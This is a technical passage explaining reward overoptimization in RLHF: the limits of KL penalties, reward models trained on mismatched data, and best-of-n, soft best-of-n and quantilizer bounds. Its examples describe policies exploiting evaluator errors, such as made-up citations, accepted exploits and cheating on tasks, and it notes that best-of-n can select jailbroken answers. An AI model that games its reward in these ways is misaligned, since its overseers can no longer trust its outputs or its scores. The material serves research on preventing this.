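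GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace much of the loss of variety to the target distribution itself. At β = 0.001, which is within the range people use, a score difference of 0.01 between two answers changes their relative probability by a factor of 22,000, so even a perfect optimizer would almost always give the same answer. The researchers suggest raising the reward for good answers that the reference policy rarely gives, which improved variety without lowering quality in both language and chemistry models.

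The KL penalty's role in limiting overoptimization is to keep the policy where the evaluator is reliable. It can do this only indirectly, because its formula contains no information about the evaluator's accuracy, but it does help in practice. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty led to a much better policy with an ordinary reward model, but a worse one with a reward model designed not to overrate unfamiliar responses. This fits the view that the penalty compensates for overrated responses and makes the policy worse when there are few of them. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty acted much like stopping training early. Rare but enormous scoring errors can also overwhelm it.

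The penalty also cannot separate good responses from bad ones that receive the same score. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies this problem for evaluators that only accept or reject an answer. On any given prompt, exploits make up the same share of accepted answers at the optimum as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Their share across all prompts can still rise. Suppose an easy prompt and a hard prompt are sampled equally often. The reference policy gets 90 percent of its answers to the easy prompt accepted, all honest, and 10 percent of its answers to the hard prompt, half of them exploits. Exploits are then 5 percent of all accepted answers. If training brings acceptance to nearly 100 percent on both prompts, exploits rise to about 25 percent, even though their share on each prompt is unchanged.

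### How much safety closeness to the reference provides

A more ambitious argument is that the penalty makes unexpected dangerous behavior unlikely. A policy that begins by imitating people, and is penalized for departing from that starting point, should rarely do something that no person would do. Skeptics reply that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural, and that a model can lay out a harmful plan in ordinary prose.

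The formula for π* supports part of each position. For a behavior with a small reference probability q to make up half of the policy's responses, its score advantage must be about β · log(1/q). At β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million behavior needs an advantage of 1.4 points, and a one-in-a-billion behavior needs 2.1. Rarity gives some protection, but making a behavior a thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 points to the advantage it needs. An evaluator that overrates the behavior by three points would give it more than enough advantage in both cases.

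The KL penalty does not depend on how harmful a change is. Rewording a thousand-token answer at an average of 0.02 nats per token adds 20 nats of KL divergence, while a decision to cheat on a task may add only a few. Carrying out the plan then adds little more, because once the decision is made, the remaining steps are likely under the reference policy too. Staying close to a well-behaved reference is therefore a useful defense against behavior that the reference almost never shows and the evaluator overrates only slightly, but a weak one against behavior that the reference already shows fairly often or that the evaluator rewards heavily.

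## When the KL reference is not the data the reward model was trained on

The KL penalty grows as a policy moves away from the reference policy, but how trustworthy the scores are depends on the policy's distance from the reward model's own data, the validation distribution. The made-up citations example assumed that this data came from the reference policy. That was roughly true for InstructGPT, but in other cases the data can be very different from what the reference policy produces.

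Suppose a developer borrows a reward model trained on the outputs of a chat model that answers arithmetic questions briefly. Only one in a thousand of those outputs shows its working, while the developer's reference policy shows its working 80 percent of the time. The reward model scores brief answers correctly but overrates worked answers by one point. As in the made-up citations example, its root-mean-square error on its training data is only 0.032. The table compares four policies that differ only in how often they show their working. The amplification factor is √(1 + χ²) from the earlier error bound, with χ² measured from the reward model's training data.

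| Share of worked answers | KL from the reference (nats) | Amplification factor | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (the reference itself) | 0 | 25.3 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.22 | 31.6 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.15 | 3.3 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 1.54 | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The reference policy has a KL penalty of zero, even though it is already far outside the reward model's data. Moving to 1 percent worked answers removes nearly all of the error but adds a penalty of 0.154 points at β = 0.1. Raising β would only keep the policy closer to the reference policy, where the scores are wrong. An accurately scored answer can still be a bad one, and if readers benefit from seeing the working, the policy in the last row may be the worst of the four.

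### How the two come apart

The simplest cause of this mismatch is training the reward model on other models' outputs. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) warns that developers who use public preference datasets cannot expect the resulting reward model to judge their own model's responses well. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open models, offers some support. Meta's reward models beat the alternatives on test sets collected from Llama 2-Chat, the model they were meant to train. But the test sets were also Meta's own, so the advantage may partly reflect a way of labeling shared by the training and test data.

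Data from a developer's own models can also become outdated. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose developers retrained the reward model as new batches of comparisons arrived. On batches collected after their training data, the reward models were correct about 55 to 60 percent of the time for static chat data and 50 to 55 percent for interactive chats, where guessing gives 50. The reward model trained on the late December 2024 batch scored 74.2 percent on that batch's static data and 66.9 percent on its interactive chats. These figures show that a reward model's accuracy on one batch may be a poor guide to its accuracy on later ones, but they don't isolate the effect of a changed policy, because users' prompts and labelers' preferences may also have changed between batches.

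Mixing data from several models gives some protection. If the reference policy wrote a tenth of the responses in the data, no response can be more than ten times as likely under the reference as in the data. If the prompts also match, the amplification factor at the reference is at most √10, or about 3.2. Older policies in the mixture help only to the extent that they wrote the kinds of response the current policy favors.

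*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, tested what happens when developers reuse a reward model for a new policy. The researchers ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from the same 8-billion-parameter policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. When the reward model came from the policy's model family and had seen similar prompts, its benchmark score hardly affected the results. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as one trained directly on the same preference data, which averaged 60.3. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model had learned from different prompts. It dropped most when the reward model was built from a different starting model, and even top-scoring reward models then often failed to improve the policy. Weakening the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap.

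Unfamiliar responses cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from the same untrained policy, and the benchmark score predicted those results well (correlation 0.87). Many of the reward models could therefore judge the policy's initial outputs. The problems arose during training, and the effect of the starting model suggests that a reward model's internal makeup matters as well as its data. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar experience at Alibaba, where a higher benchmark score did not reliably lead to a better policy after training, but it does not identify the cause.

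### Prompt mismatch times policy mismatch

Tang and colleagues separate the part of the amplification that comes from new prompts from the part that comes from new responses. Let ρ be the distribution of prompts the policy faces, and ρ_label the distribution of prompts in the preference data. Let π be the current policy, and μ the policy, or mixture of policies, that wrote the responses in that data. The probability ratio for a prompt x and response y is then a product:

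w(x, y) = [ρ(x) / ρ_label(x)] · [π(y|x) / μ(y|x)].

The square of the amplification factor is the average of w² over the preference data. For each prompt, average the squared response ratio over μ's responses. Replacing that average with its largest value over all prompts lets it come outside the average over prompts, which leaves

√(1 + χ²) ≤ C_prompt · C_policy,

where

C_prompt = √E_ρ_label[(ρ/ρ_label)²] and C_policy = max over x of √E_μ[(π/μ)²].

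Suppose 2 percent of the labeled prompts are medical, but half of the prompts in policy training are, with the mix otherwise unchanged. C_prompt is then √(0.5²/0.02 + 0.5²/0.98), or 3.6. If C_policy is 3, the total amplification is at most 10.7. Error can be amplified 3.6 times even when the policy is identical to μ and C_policy is 1. The KL penalty does not measure the change in prompts, because it compares two policies' responses to the same prompts.

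Taking the maximum over prompts can make the limit very loose. If the response factor is 10 on one prompt in a hundred and 1 on the rest, and the prompts match, the true amplification is 1.4, while the product is 10. Separating the prompt and response factors still helps in deciding what to label next, since new answers to old prompts will not fix a shortage of medical questions.

Tang and colleagues use one symbol for both the reference policy and the policy that wrote the labeled responses. When the two policies are the same, C_policy measures a distance from the reference. Otherwise, developers need the probabilities of μ, the policy that wrote the responses, to calculate C_policy, and they may have no way to get them for a public dataset written by many models.

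### Staying where the reward model has data

One remedy is to model the distribution of the reward model's training data and keep the policy within it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO). Its experiments include a mismatch between the initial policy and the reward models' data, because the policy starts as Alpaca-7B while the reward models are trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, relabeled by a larger gold reward model.

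BSPO gives the reward model a second output that predicts the next token in the reward model's own training data. A token is unsupported if its predicted probability is below 1 in 10,000. In ordinary PPO, a separate network estimates the future reward of each partial response. BSPO sets this estimate to a fixed low value after an unsupported token and otherwise estimates it as PPO does. The policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens, but it receives no extra penalty for a supported response that the reference would rarely give.

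To check whether support matters, the researchers compared responses produced during training with the initial model's answers to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9 percent of comparisons when the responses were supported (about the same as on its test set), but on 58.1 percent when they were not. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so other changes in the policy late in training may account for some of the difference.

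True reward kept rising under BSPO with reward models of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, while most of the alternatives overoptimized. With KL penalties of several strengths, true reward rose consistently only close to the initial policy, whereas BSPO continued to avoid overoptimization at larger KL divergences. This is good evidence that the KL penalty prevents some safe policy changes and permits some unsafe ones, at least when a gold model is used in place of people.

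BSPO assumes that the data contain responses worth learning, because it looks for the best policy within them. Its test for coverage is also weak. A token that opens a made-up citation once in a thousand times easily passes the 1-in-10,000 threshold, even though such responses are outside the validated region. A long response can also consist entirely of supported tokens and still be unlike anything in the data. Dai and colleagues leave unfamiliar prompts as an open problem, since the reward model may not be able to judge any response to some of them.

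### Moving or combining references

A simpler approach is to bring the starting policy closer to the data before optimization. When the stored responses come from other models, developers can first fine-tune their model on the preferred ones. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treats this step as a setting to tune, testing each training method with and without it, and with the stored responses or either of two selections of the model's own responses. No selection was always best. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method explained below, often did better with randomly chosen pairs than with pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

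In the arithmetic example, fine-tuning on the stored answers would make the policy's answers brief, whether or not that is desirable. Replacing the stored answers with the model's own avoids this, but the new answers need labels. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* used an existing reward model for labeling, so that reward model's training data would need to cover the answers it labels.

Developers can also penalize distance from several references, such as their own initial policy and a model that imitates the reward model's data. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) solves this case exactly. With the usual direction of KL divergence, a weighted sum of penalties has the same optimum as one penalty toward a single combined reference, which is the weighted geometric mean of the references, rescaled to sum to one. If any reference gives a response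 zero probability, so does the combined one. With the opposite direction of KL, the combined reference is a weighted arithmetic average, which includes every response that at least one of the references can produce.

In the arithmetic example, the developer's policy shows its working 80 percent of the time, and the reward model's data shows it 0.1 percent of the time. With equal weights, the geometric mean shows working about 6 percent of the time, for an amplification factor of 2.1, while the ordinary average shows it 40 percent of the time, for a factor of 12.7. The geometric mean is therefore safer for keeping scores reliable, but it can rule out good responses that only one of the models gives.

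The paper contains no experiments. Its algorithms also assume that new comparisons are collected on responses drawn from the combined reference, so the data matches the reference again. Adding a second reference while keeping an old reward model does not provide those comparisons.

### Reweighting the comparisons already collected

A reward model that cannot fit every comparison has to make errors somewhere, and developers can choose where. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. If μ wrote the responses a and b, and π is the current policy, the weight is

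w(a, b) = [π(a)/μ(a)] · [π(b)/μ(b)].

With unlimited data from μ, the weighted training loss equals the ordinary loss on pairs from π. In a toy experiment with two-dimensional actions, the reward model was too simple to fit the whole reward function. Training it with the exact weights made it accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stalled.

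Exact weights are impractical for language models. In the earlier example, made-up citations went from 0.1 percent of responses under the old policy to half under the new one. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective size of a weighted sample by dividing the number of examples by the average squared weight. That average is 1 + χ², or about 250, for one response, and 250², or about 63,000, for an independent pair. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons therefore has an effective size of about two. Both responses have made-up citations in a quarter of the new policy's pairs, but in only one in a million of the old policy's, so the dataset probably contains no such pairs.

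The researchers therefore made the weights nearly equal by capping each one at about ten and raising it to the power 0.001. A comparison that has become a million times as likely then counts only 0.2 percent more than an unchanged one, and one that has become a millionth as likely counts 1.4 percent less.

The full method also moves the KL reference to the current policy in each round. On summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model, a gold reward model preferred the policy's output to a reference summary 62.9 percent of the time after PPO and 73.6 percent after three rounds of the full method. When GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied both the training labels and the final judgments, the corresponding figures were 57.0 and 70.4 percent.

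It is much less clear that the reweighting caused these gains. In a separate comparison with one random seed, PPO reached 59.6 percent. Moving the KL reference while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5 percent, and two rounds of the full method reached 68.6 percent. That 1.1-point difference is smaller than the variation between seeds in the main experiment, which was about 3 points. Without the cap, exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 all beat PPO, and larger exponents were not consistently better. Most of the early improvement seems to come from letting the policy move away from its starting point, which fits the earlier finding that resetting the reference can raise true reward. A third round of the full method reached 71.7 percent, so retraining the reward model may add more over time.

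*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* suggests reducing the need for weights by replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people will prefer. This model doesn't have to compress people's choices into one score per response. If it fit perfectly, its predictions would not depend on where the training responses came from, but with limited data it still learns less about rare pairs.

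Reweighting cannot correct for responses that are missing from the data. If an exploit appears once in ten million responses under μ, a set of 100,000 comparisons, with 200,000 responses, has about a 2 percent chance of containing an example. Language models give every text some probability, so the mathematical condition on coverage holds, but it guarantees a correct result only with unlimited data. Off-policy correction also requires the probability of every stored response under the policy that wrote it, which rules out many public datasets.

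### Learning directly from stored preferences

The mismatch also affects methods that have no separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the best KL-penalized policy to replace the reward with β · log(π/reference), then trains the policy π to make the recorded choices likely under the Bradley–Terry formula. Because it generates no new responses during training, DPO restrains the policy only on the stored responses and can raise the probability of others that nobody has compared. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* that this weakens the penalty as the policy moves.

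Their remedy multiplies each comparison's loss by a capped weight of the same kind, with the reference policy as μ. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to summarize, again using a gold reward model to score the results. With a weak penalty, β = 0.01, most of the alternatives peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then got worse. The weighted version kept improving or stayed level, and stopped moving away from the reference at about 30 nats. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.1 percent for ordinary DPO.

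The method assumes that the stored responses came from the reference or from a similar source. When the policy moves away from those responses, the method protects it by stopping further learning. Nguyen and colleagues found that the stored responses became less likely under the policy during training, which reduced their weights and shrank the updates. They compare the effect to early stopping.

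## Best-of-n sampling as a measurable amount of optimization

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a reference policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. It changes no weights, so the reference policy could have produced every output on its own, but the selection amounts to a new policy because it makes high-scoring responses more common. Developers can calculate an upper limit on the new policy's distance from the reference before they generate anything. The distance of a trained policy, by contrast, depends on the penalty, the random seed and when training stops.

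Best-of-n also limits how common any response can become. It can return a response only if that response is among the n draws, which is at most n times as likely as getting it in a single draw. A response that the reference gives once in a thousand draws can therefore make up at most 1.6 percent of outputs at n = 16, even if the evaluator ranks it above everything else. The size of the evaluator's error matters only if it changes the ranking. Once made-up citations rank first, overrating them by a hundred points makes them no more common than overrating them by one, whereas under a KL penalty the larger error makes them much more common.

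### The distance for a given n

Each response has a rank u, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than it does. We assume for now that no two responses tie, so a random response from the reference is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of n responses ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. The derivative of u^n, n·u^(n−1), is the probability density of the winner's rank. The reference's density is 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the ratio of a response's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the reference. This ratio reaches n only at u = 1, the top of the ranking.

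The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs of best-of-n:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · [log n + (n−1)·log u] du = log n − (n−1)/n.

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n over those outputs. The squared ratio averages 1 + χ² over the reference's responses, and the square root of that average is the amplification factor from the earlier error bound. This factor equals n/√(2n − 1), or about √(n/2) when n is large.

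| n | KL from the reference (nats) | Average rank of the output | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.5 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 22.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% | 173 |

The average rank is n/(n + 1), which is also the probability that the evaluator prefers the selected response to a fresh one from the reference. If we draw n + 1 responses and set one aside at random as the opponent, the best of all n + 1 is among the other n with probability n/(n + 1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the win rate by the evaluator's own scores is at most n/(n + 1).

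Increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 draws improves the average rank by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but makes the amplification factor almost eight times as large. KL divergence rises only from 5.9 to 10 nats, because doubling n never adds more than 0.69 nats, so it barely reflects the growth in amplification.

### When scores tie

Beirami and colleagues show that log n − (n−1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, although many papers treat it as the exact value. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n returns the higher-scoring output almost every time, and the KL divergence approaches log(2), or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

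The example of made-up citations shows the same gap. Suppose the evaluator scores responses with made-up citations above all others and scores the others equally. They appear in one in a thousand of the reference's responses, so the chance that at least one of n draws contains them is 1 − 0.999^n. At n = 693 this is 50 percent, which gives the half-and-half policy. The formula gives a distance of 5.54 nats for that policy, but the true distance is 2.76 nats. The formula assumes that every extra draw can still improve on the best so far. Once one draw contains made-up citations, no later draw can score higher, and choosing at random among responses with equal scores adds no distance from the reference.

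The formula is nearly exact when the evaluator's scores are distinct and the model seldom writes the same response twice, as is common with long, open-ended answers. Beirami and colleagues found that it overstated the distance even at about 20 draws when they asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google for the capital of France. It can also overstate the distance for pass/fail evaluators, which produce many ties. For the earlier policy whose programs pass their tests 40 percent of the time, the distance stays below 0.92 nats however large n is.

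Researchers often compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning by plotting the reward each method achieves against its KL divergence. Those who use the formula overstate the divergence of best-of-n, so its true trade-off between reward and divergence is at least as good as their plots show.

The exact KL divergence can also level off and then rise again as n grows. In another of Beirami and colleagues' examples, a model has five possible outputs, and the highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The divergence levels off at about 1.4 nats while best-of-n keeps returning the second-best output, then climbs toward 9.2 nats as n approaches 10,000 and the rare output starts to appear among the draws. A developer who saw the divergence settle at n = 100 might wrongly conclude that more draws would change nothing.

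### More draws find better answers and larger errors

The KL divergence of best-of-n doesn't depend on whether the evaluator's scores are right. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) account for the evaluator's accuracy by measuring its root-mean-square error s on responses from the reference policy. They then compare best-of-n with a better policy π*. The *regret* is the average true reward of π* minus that of best-of-n.

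Regret depends on how well the reference covers the responses that π* favors. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by

C = E_π*[π*(y)/reference(y)],

which equals 1 + χ²(π*‖reference). A large C means poor coverage. If π* always gives a kind of answer that makes up 1 percent of the reference's responses, and otherwise leaves the probabilities alone, C is 100.

They prove that no selection method can guarantee a regret below ¼·√C·s when C is at least 16. With C = 100 and s = 0.05, that floor is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator with s = 0.05 could be wrong by 0.5 on 1 percent of the reference's responses and right about everything else. If those responses appear much better than the rest, there is no way to tell from the evaluator's scores whether they really are. The earlier ceiling on the error also contains √C·s, so for the worst evaluators that ceiling is not high merely because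 the proof is loose.

Best-of-n does not always reach this floor. Leaving out a constant, Huang and colleagues bound its regret by

R·C·log(R/s)/n + √n·s,

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term falls as n grows, because more draws make it likelier that a response as good as those from π* is among them. The second term rises, because more draws also make it likelier that the winner is a response the evaluator badly overrates. Its √n matches the growth of the amplification factor in the table.

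The best n balances the two terms. The guarantee then shrinks in proportion to s^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, while the floor shrinks in proportion to s. Making the evaluator eight times as accurate therefore improves the best-of-n guarantee only about fourfold. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which best-of-n does this badly, and others in which its regret grows with √n. No choice of n fixes this, because n controls both how widely best-of-n searches and how heavily it relies on the scores. Huang and colleagues propose a more complicated selection rule, InferenceTimePessimism, that reaches the floor up to a constant.

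These are worst cases. Best-of-n does better when there is a limit on how many times likelier π* makes any response than the reference does. With a well-chosen n, it then comes close to the best possible guarantee for that limit. When answers are either right or wrong, the limit equals C, so best-of-n loses little.

Huang and colleagues ran experiments on questions of this kind. On grade-school math problems, with the smallest of their four reward models (1.4 billion parameters), accuracy rose with n and then fell, much like the decline Gao and colleagues had measured with a gold reward model. Using this reward model to choose the best of 8,192 responses from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, left accuracy 5.6 percent below the reference policy's. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model and the same n, accuracy was 13.1 percent above the reference policy's. Whether a given n lowers accuracy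 therefore depends on the evaluator.

### Judging best-of-n by win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reply that average reward is often the wrong goal. People usually supply comparisons rather than scores, so a true numerical reward may not even exist. Also, multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten changes its squared error but not which response best-of-n selects. They instead ask how often the policy's response is truly better than one from the reference. They measure the evaluator's error, p, as how often it misjudges which of two reference responses is better.

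Measured by win rate, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The two results are compatible because they count losses differently. Huang and colleagues' hard cases depend on rare responses with large differences in reward, but in a win rate a response can lose only one comparison, however bad it is. If 1 percent of best-of-n's answers delete a user's files, those answers lower its win rate by at most one percentage point, the same as if they were dull. Win rate is a sensible measure for chat or creative writing, where few answers are disastrous, but a poor one for rare and severe harm. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small comparison error does not guarantee a small loss in average reward.

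Large n is still risky, even for win rate. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so the evaluator's comparison error can grow by at most a factor of n. The bound accounts for this growth with the term n·p·log(1/p), again leaving out a constant. If the evaluator misjudges 5 percent of comparisons, that term passes 1, the largest possible shortfall in win rate, at n = 7. Best-of-n often works well with many more draws than that, so the theory is more useful for understanding how the risk grows than for choosing n.

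### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n can reduce the risk by not always choosing the highest-scoring response. It draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(score/β). A very small β gives ordinary best-of-n, while a very large β makes the choice almost uniform, which is almost the same as sampling from the reference policy.

As n grows with β fixed, the output distribution of soft best-of-n sampling approaches the best KL-penalized policy, given by the exponential formula, without any training. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, up to a constant, and that no faster rate holds in general.

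Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound its distance from the reference. For rewards between 0 and R,

KL ≤ log( n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−R/β)) ).

The right-hand side never exceeds log n or R/β, so the policy stays within a fixed distance even with unlimited draws. If the evaluator overrates made-up citations by one point and β = 0.25, their share of soft best-of-n outputs approaches 5 percent as n grows. Ordinary best-of-n would return them more than 99.99 percent of the time at n = 10,000. However, the share under soft best-of-n again depends on the size of the error, and it approaches 99 percent at the same β if the evaluator overrates the citations by three points.

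Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret, this time against the policy with the highest true reward:

regret ≤ √V·(√C_proxy + √C_true) + 2R·√(½·log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n)) + β·log C_true.

C_proxy is 1 divided by the reference's probability of giving one of the responses with the highest proxy reward, and C_true is the same for true reward. V is an average of the squared errors that gives extra weight to large ones. It ranges from the ordinary mean squared error, when the choice is very soft, to the square of the largest error on any response, in ordinary best-of-n. Softening makes the bound less sensitive to rare, large errors, but adds β·log C_true to it because a softer choice sometimes passes over the best response.

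Unlike Huang and colleagues' bound, this one does not grow with n. But for ordinary best-of-n, it requires a limit on the evaluator's worst error anywhere, which no held-out test can establish. It is also probably useless for long texts, because the reference's probability of producing the highest-scoring response is tiny, which makes C_proxy huge.

In a small experiment, Aminian and colleagues drew responses from a 1-billion-parameter model to prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, and used a language model judge's scores as the true reward. Quality fell at large n with the weaker of two reward models, and softening reduced the decline. This supports the general idea of softening but doesn't help much in choosing β for another evaluator.

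### Quantilizers

Before large language models were in wide use, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a related way to limit optimization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a *quantilizer* ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the actions people would normally take. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under that distribution. If costs are never negative, the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of sampling from the trusted distribution. Sriraman and Block's remedy for large n similarly draws many responses and picks one at random from the top 1/M, so drawing more does not weaken the guarantee.

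A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap as best-of-n, but it treats all responses above its cutoff alike, while best-of-n favors the very top of the ranking. With a cap of 1,000 and no ties, the average rank is 99.95 percent for the quantilizer and 99.90 percent for best-of-n. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is also higher, at log(1,000) = 6.91 nats compared with 5.91 for best-of-n. At equal KL divergence, best-of-n has the higher win rate by the evaluator's scores. Which method optimizes more gently therefore depends on whether a developer measures the average log-ratio or the largest ratio. The largest ratio limits how much more likely a rare bad response can become.

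Lowering q can produce the same abrupt failures as lowering a KL penalty. If outputs with made-up citations rank highest and are 0.1 percent of the trusted distribution, they are 1 percent of a quantilizer's outputs at q = 0.1, 10 percent at q = 0.01 and all of them at q = 0.001. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the quantilizer fails, possibly suddenly, and asks where a trusted distribution would come from.

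The guarantee also depends on the assumption that costs are never negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee disappears if the proxy can be wrong by any amount in either direction. Large hidden benefits from some actions can then offset large hidden harms from others, so a good average under the trusted distribution no longer limits the harm in its top fraction.

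Carey tested quantilizers that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. They earned more true reward than agents trained to maximize the proxy, and those agents gamed it in all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at controlling a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at pinball. In theory, the guarantee applied only to pinball, though the trained networks only approximated true quantilizers.

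### What a cap on probability ratios leaves open

Capping n limits how much more likely a bad response becomes, but not how bad it is. Suppose the reference takes some destructive action once in a million responses and loses 10,000 points each time. Its average loss is 0.01 points per response, which would be easy to overlook. If the evaluator ranks that action first, best-of-1,000 sampling takes it about once in a thousand responses, and the average loss rises to 10 points. The guarantee still holds, because the average loss grew by no more than a factor of 1,000.

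The reference model could have produced every output, but this is also weak reassurance, because language models give almost any text some probability. Beirami and colleagues point out that people can jailbreak a model (get it to break its safety rules) by using best-of-n to select harmful answers instead of helpful ones.

Best-of-n sampling makes no response more than n times likelier than under the original model, but this limit holds only when developers sample n responses and select one. Several research groups instead train models to imitate the outputs of best-of-n, which avoids generating n responses every time. The trained model has new weights and may make some responses more than n times likelier.

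The cap also compounds when a system makes many decisions in a row. If an agent chooses the best of four options at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 4^10 (about a million) times as likely as under the reference. Taylor found a similar weakness in quantilizers, which behave poorly in repeated games.

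## How true reward changes with distance from the starting policy

The bounds on best-of-n describe worst cases. To learn what usually happens, researchers have to measure true reward at many distances from the starting policy, and collecting enough human ratings for that is expensive. Gao and colleagues used their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters and fitted simple formulas to the results. Much of the later work on overoptimization uses their setup or builds on their curves.

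### Two curves for true reward

The experiments used InstructGPT's prompts and training methods. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and trained on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons, with the rest kept for testing. The response with the higher gold score always won, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

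Their formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Earlier in 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* had reported that reward rose roughly in proportion to this square root during training. This is expected for small changes to a policy, because the average reward changes in proportion to the change in probabilities, while KL divergence grows with the square of that change. If two responses start out equally likely, raising the share of one from 50 to 51 percent produces a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats. Doubling the change, by raising the share to 52 percent, quadruples the divergence to 0.0008 nats.

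Gao and colleagues found that true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. As d increases, the α term adds more to the gain and the β term subtracts more from it.

True reward peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where true reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, α − β·log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where true reward is β·e^(α/β − 1).

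Both coefficients cancel when distance and gain are measured relative to their values at the peak. If x is d divided by its value at the peak, the gain is x(2 − x) times the peak gain under best-of-n and x(1 − log x) times the peak gain under reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence relative to its value at the peak | Best-of-n, share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning, share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
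| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| Nine times | −300% | −30% |

Both curves are fairly flat near the top, so a developer who misjudges the best KL divergence by a factor of two loses at most 17 percent of the gain. The decline is much gentler than in the example of made-up citations, where a modest cut in the penalty ruined the policy. One likely reason is that the curves average over many prompts, and the proxy fails at different points on different prompts. The researchers note that scores on individual questions do not follow such a clean trend.

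The evidence is better for the best-of-n formula than for the reinforcement learning one. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it predicted true reward well when they later extended the runs to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they tried several formulas and kept the one that fitted and extrapolated best. That formula cannot be right close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this but makes the extrapolation substantially worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

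The coefficients changed smoothly as proxy reward models grew. In reinforcement learning, a single α worked for proxies of every size, and only β fell with size. The formula for the peak's location has β in an exponent, so a small reduction in β can move the peak much farther out and raise the true reward there. If α is three times β, the peak is at e⁴, or 55 nats. Lowering β by 10 percent moves the peak to 106 nats and raises true reward there by 26 percent.

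More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on four times as much new data helped, but making four passes over the same data did not. The researchers suspected that two proxies with equal held-out loss would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, and found weak evidence for this.

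### The same distance can have different effects

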